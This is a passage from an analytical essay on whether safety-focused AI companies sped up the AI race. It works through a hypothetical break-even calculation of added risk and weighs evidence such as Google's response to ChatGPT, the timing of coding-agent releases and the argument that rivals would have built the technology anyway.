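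Askell and colleagues also ask why drug companies don't abandon safety to get to market first. They think the most likely reason is that regulation, lawsuits and customers already make unsafe drugs expensive for the seller. Similar pressures on AI companies would make an additional developer much less dangerous.

### A break-even sum

An example with invented numbers shows how the benefits and harms of a careful entrant compare. Suppose the chance of an AI catastrophe would be 20 percent without the company. Its rivals copy some of its safety practices, which cuts the risk by 2 percentage points. But the company also speeds up the field, and each month of lost preparation adds 0.5 points. The company therefore raises the overall risk if it shortens preparation by more than four months.

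If the company speeds the field up by m months, the risk is 20 − 2 + 0.5m percent. That is 18.5 percent at one month, back to 20 percent at four months, and 24 percent at a year. So the company makes the world safer only if it speeds the field up by less than four months.

The answer depends heavily on the two guesses. If the copied practices reduced risk by 5 points, the world could lose ten months because of the company before overall risk rose. If the reduction stayed at 2 points but each lost month added a full point, the limit would be two months. Gan's lower-risk scenario, in which racing carries a 25 percent chance of catastrophe, implies that each lost month adds about 1.3 points, which would lower the limit to about a month and a half.

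That figure applies to the last stretch before AI surpasses human experts, when time is most valuable. If Amodei is right that early models were too weak to teach researchers much about safety, losing a month in 2023 did far less harm than losing one near the end would. A company that brought the whole timetable forward by a year in 2022 might then have done less damage than one that shortens the last stretch by three months. But governments could have used the extra year to write laws, which doesn't require a powerful model.

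### How much the pioneers sped things up

Google's reaction to ChatGPT is the best-documented case. According to City AM's *Google boss Pichai admits OpenAI won the first round*, reports at the time said that Google's managers declared a "code red" and that its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, moved several teams onto AI to speed up the work.

Pichai has since said that without ChatGPT, Google would probably have launched its own chatbot "a few months down the line", according to Fortune (2025). He said Google's chatbot still had too many problems to release when ChatGPT appeared. NDTV reports that he compared this to 2006, when Google was working on video search and YouTube appeared unexpectedly. Free Press Journal's *Google Created ChatGPT-Like Tech First But Held Back, Says Sundar Pichai* (2026) reports him saying that Google held back a similar system, LaMDA, because it wasn't reliable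 enough.

Taken literally, this means OpenAI brought Google's first chatbot forward by a few months, which is close to the limit in the hypothetical calculation. But Pichai has an obvious reason to say that Google was nearly ready. ChatGPT also affected more than Google's launch date. It convinced investors and executives that AI would make money, and the biggest cloud companies now spend hundreds of billions of dollars a year on infrastructure. If ChatGPT started that boom even a year early, OpenAI sped up the field by much more than a few months.

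The evidence about Anthropic's coding agents is weaker. The start-up Cognition showed a coding agent, Devin, in March 2024, and Google announced one called Jules that December. Anthropic released Claude Code in February 2025, OpenAI released Codex CLI in April, and Google released Gemini CLI in June. Several companies were clearly working on the same idea, so the last two tools may not have been responses to Claude Code, despite their timing. Anthropic's sales probably mattered more than its timing, because they showed every competitor how much programmers would pay.

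A faster race to build coding agents could be more dangerous than a faster race to build chatbots, because AI companies use coding agents to build their next models. Google and Microsoft both use Claude, so Anthropic may be helping its rivals' engineers work faster, as well as giving those companies a product to copy.

An older charge is that people worried about AI started the race themselves. According to the blog Astral Codex Ten, OpenAI's creation probably started a race with DeepMind, and people convinced by Anthropic's safety pitch supplied most of an early $580 million investment in Anthropic. The scaling laws that some of Anthropic's founders had worked on also gave rich companies a reason to build bigger models.

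### Whether others would have got there anyway

The usual reply is that others would have built the technology anyway. Astral Codex Ten argues that if the careful companies slowed down, the lead would pass to those just behind, such as Facebook and Salesforce. It illustrates this with a choice between superintelligence from OpenAI in 2040 and from Facebook in 2044, both made-up dates.

Events since then have given this argument mixed support. Salesforce never became a frontier developer, and Facebook's parent, Meta, is still well behind despite spending enormous sums, so the careless runners-up may have been further back than people feared. But xAI and several Chinese companies have come much closer to the frontier, although they could learn from the pioneers' products and published research.

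The events of 2022 support the reply better. Anthropic had trained Claude by that spring and kept it private, and Google was holding back LaMDA. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November anyway, so their restraint delayed the public release of such models by a few months at most. However, OpenAI was itself a safety-focused pioneer.

Judging the companies one at a time can understate their combined effect on the race. OpenAI could say that DeepMind would have built powerful AI anyway, and Anthropic could say the same of OpenAI. Each may be right that its own effect was small, but if all three founding teams had stayed out, there might have been far fewer developers left to build it soon. A defence of the whole strategy has to compare today's world with one that has none of these companies, where powerful AI could be delayed by years.

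Internal records would help test the reply. Google's launch plans and AI budgets from before November 2022 would show whether Pichai's figure of a few months is realistic. The dates when separate labs independently made the same discovery would also help. If those dates were usually within a few months of each other, removing one company wouldn't have delayed much. But if most labs started only after another had shown that the idea worked, the pioneers bear more responsibility for speeding up the race.

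Anthropic's decision to delay its next model is a smaller test of whether its presence speeds up its rivals. Lifland estimates that the delay will set back dangerous AI by only days, which suggests that one company's timetable barely affects the field, though the company's complete absence would matter more. If OpenAI and Google keep to the training schedules they had set before the announcement, that would support the claim that other developers would reach the same capabilities anyway. If they instead use the time for their own safety work, then Anthropic's presence had been part of the reason they were hurrying.
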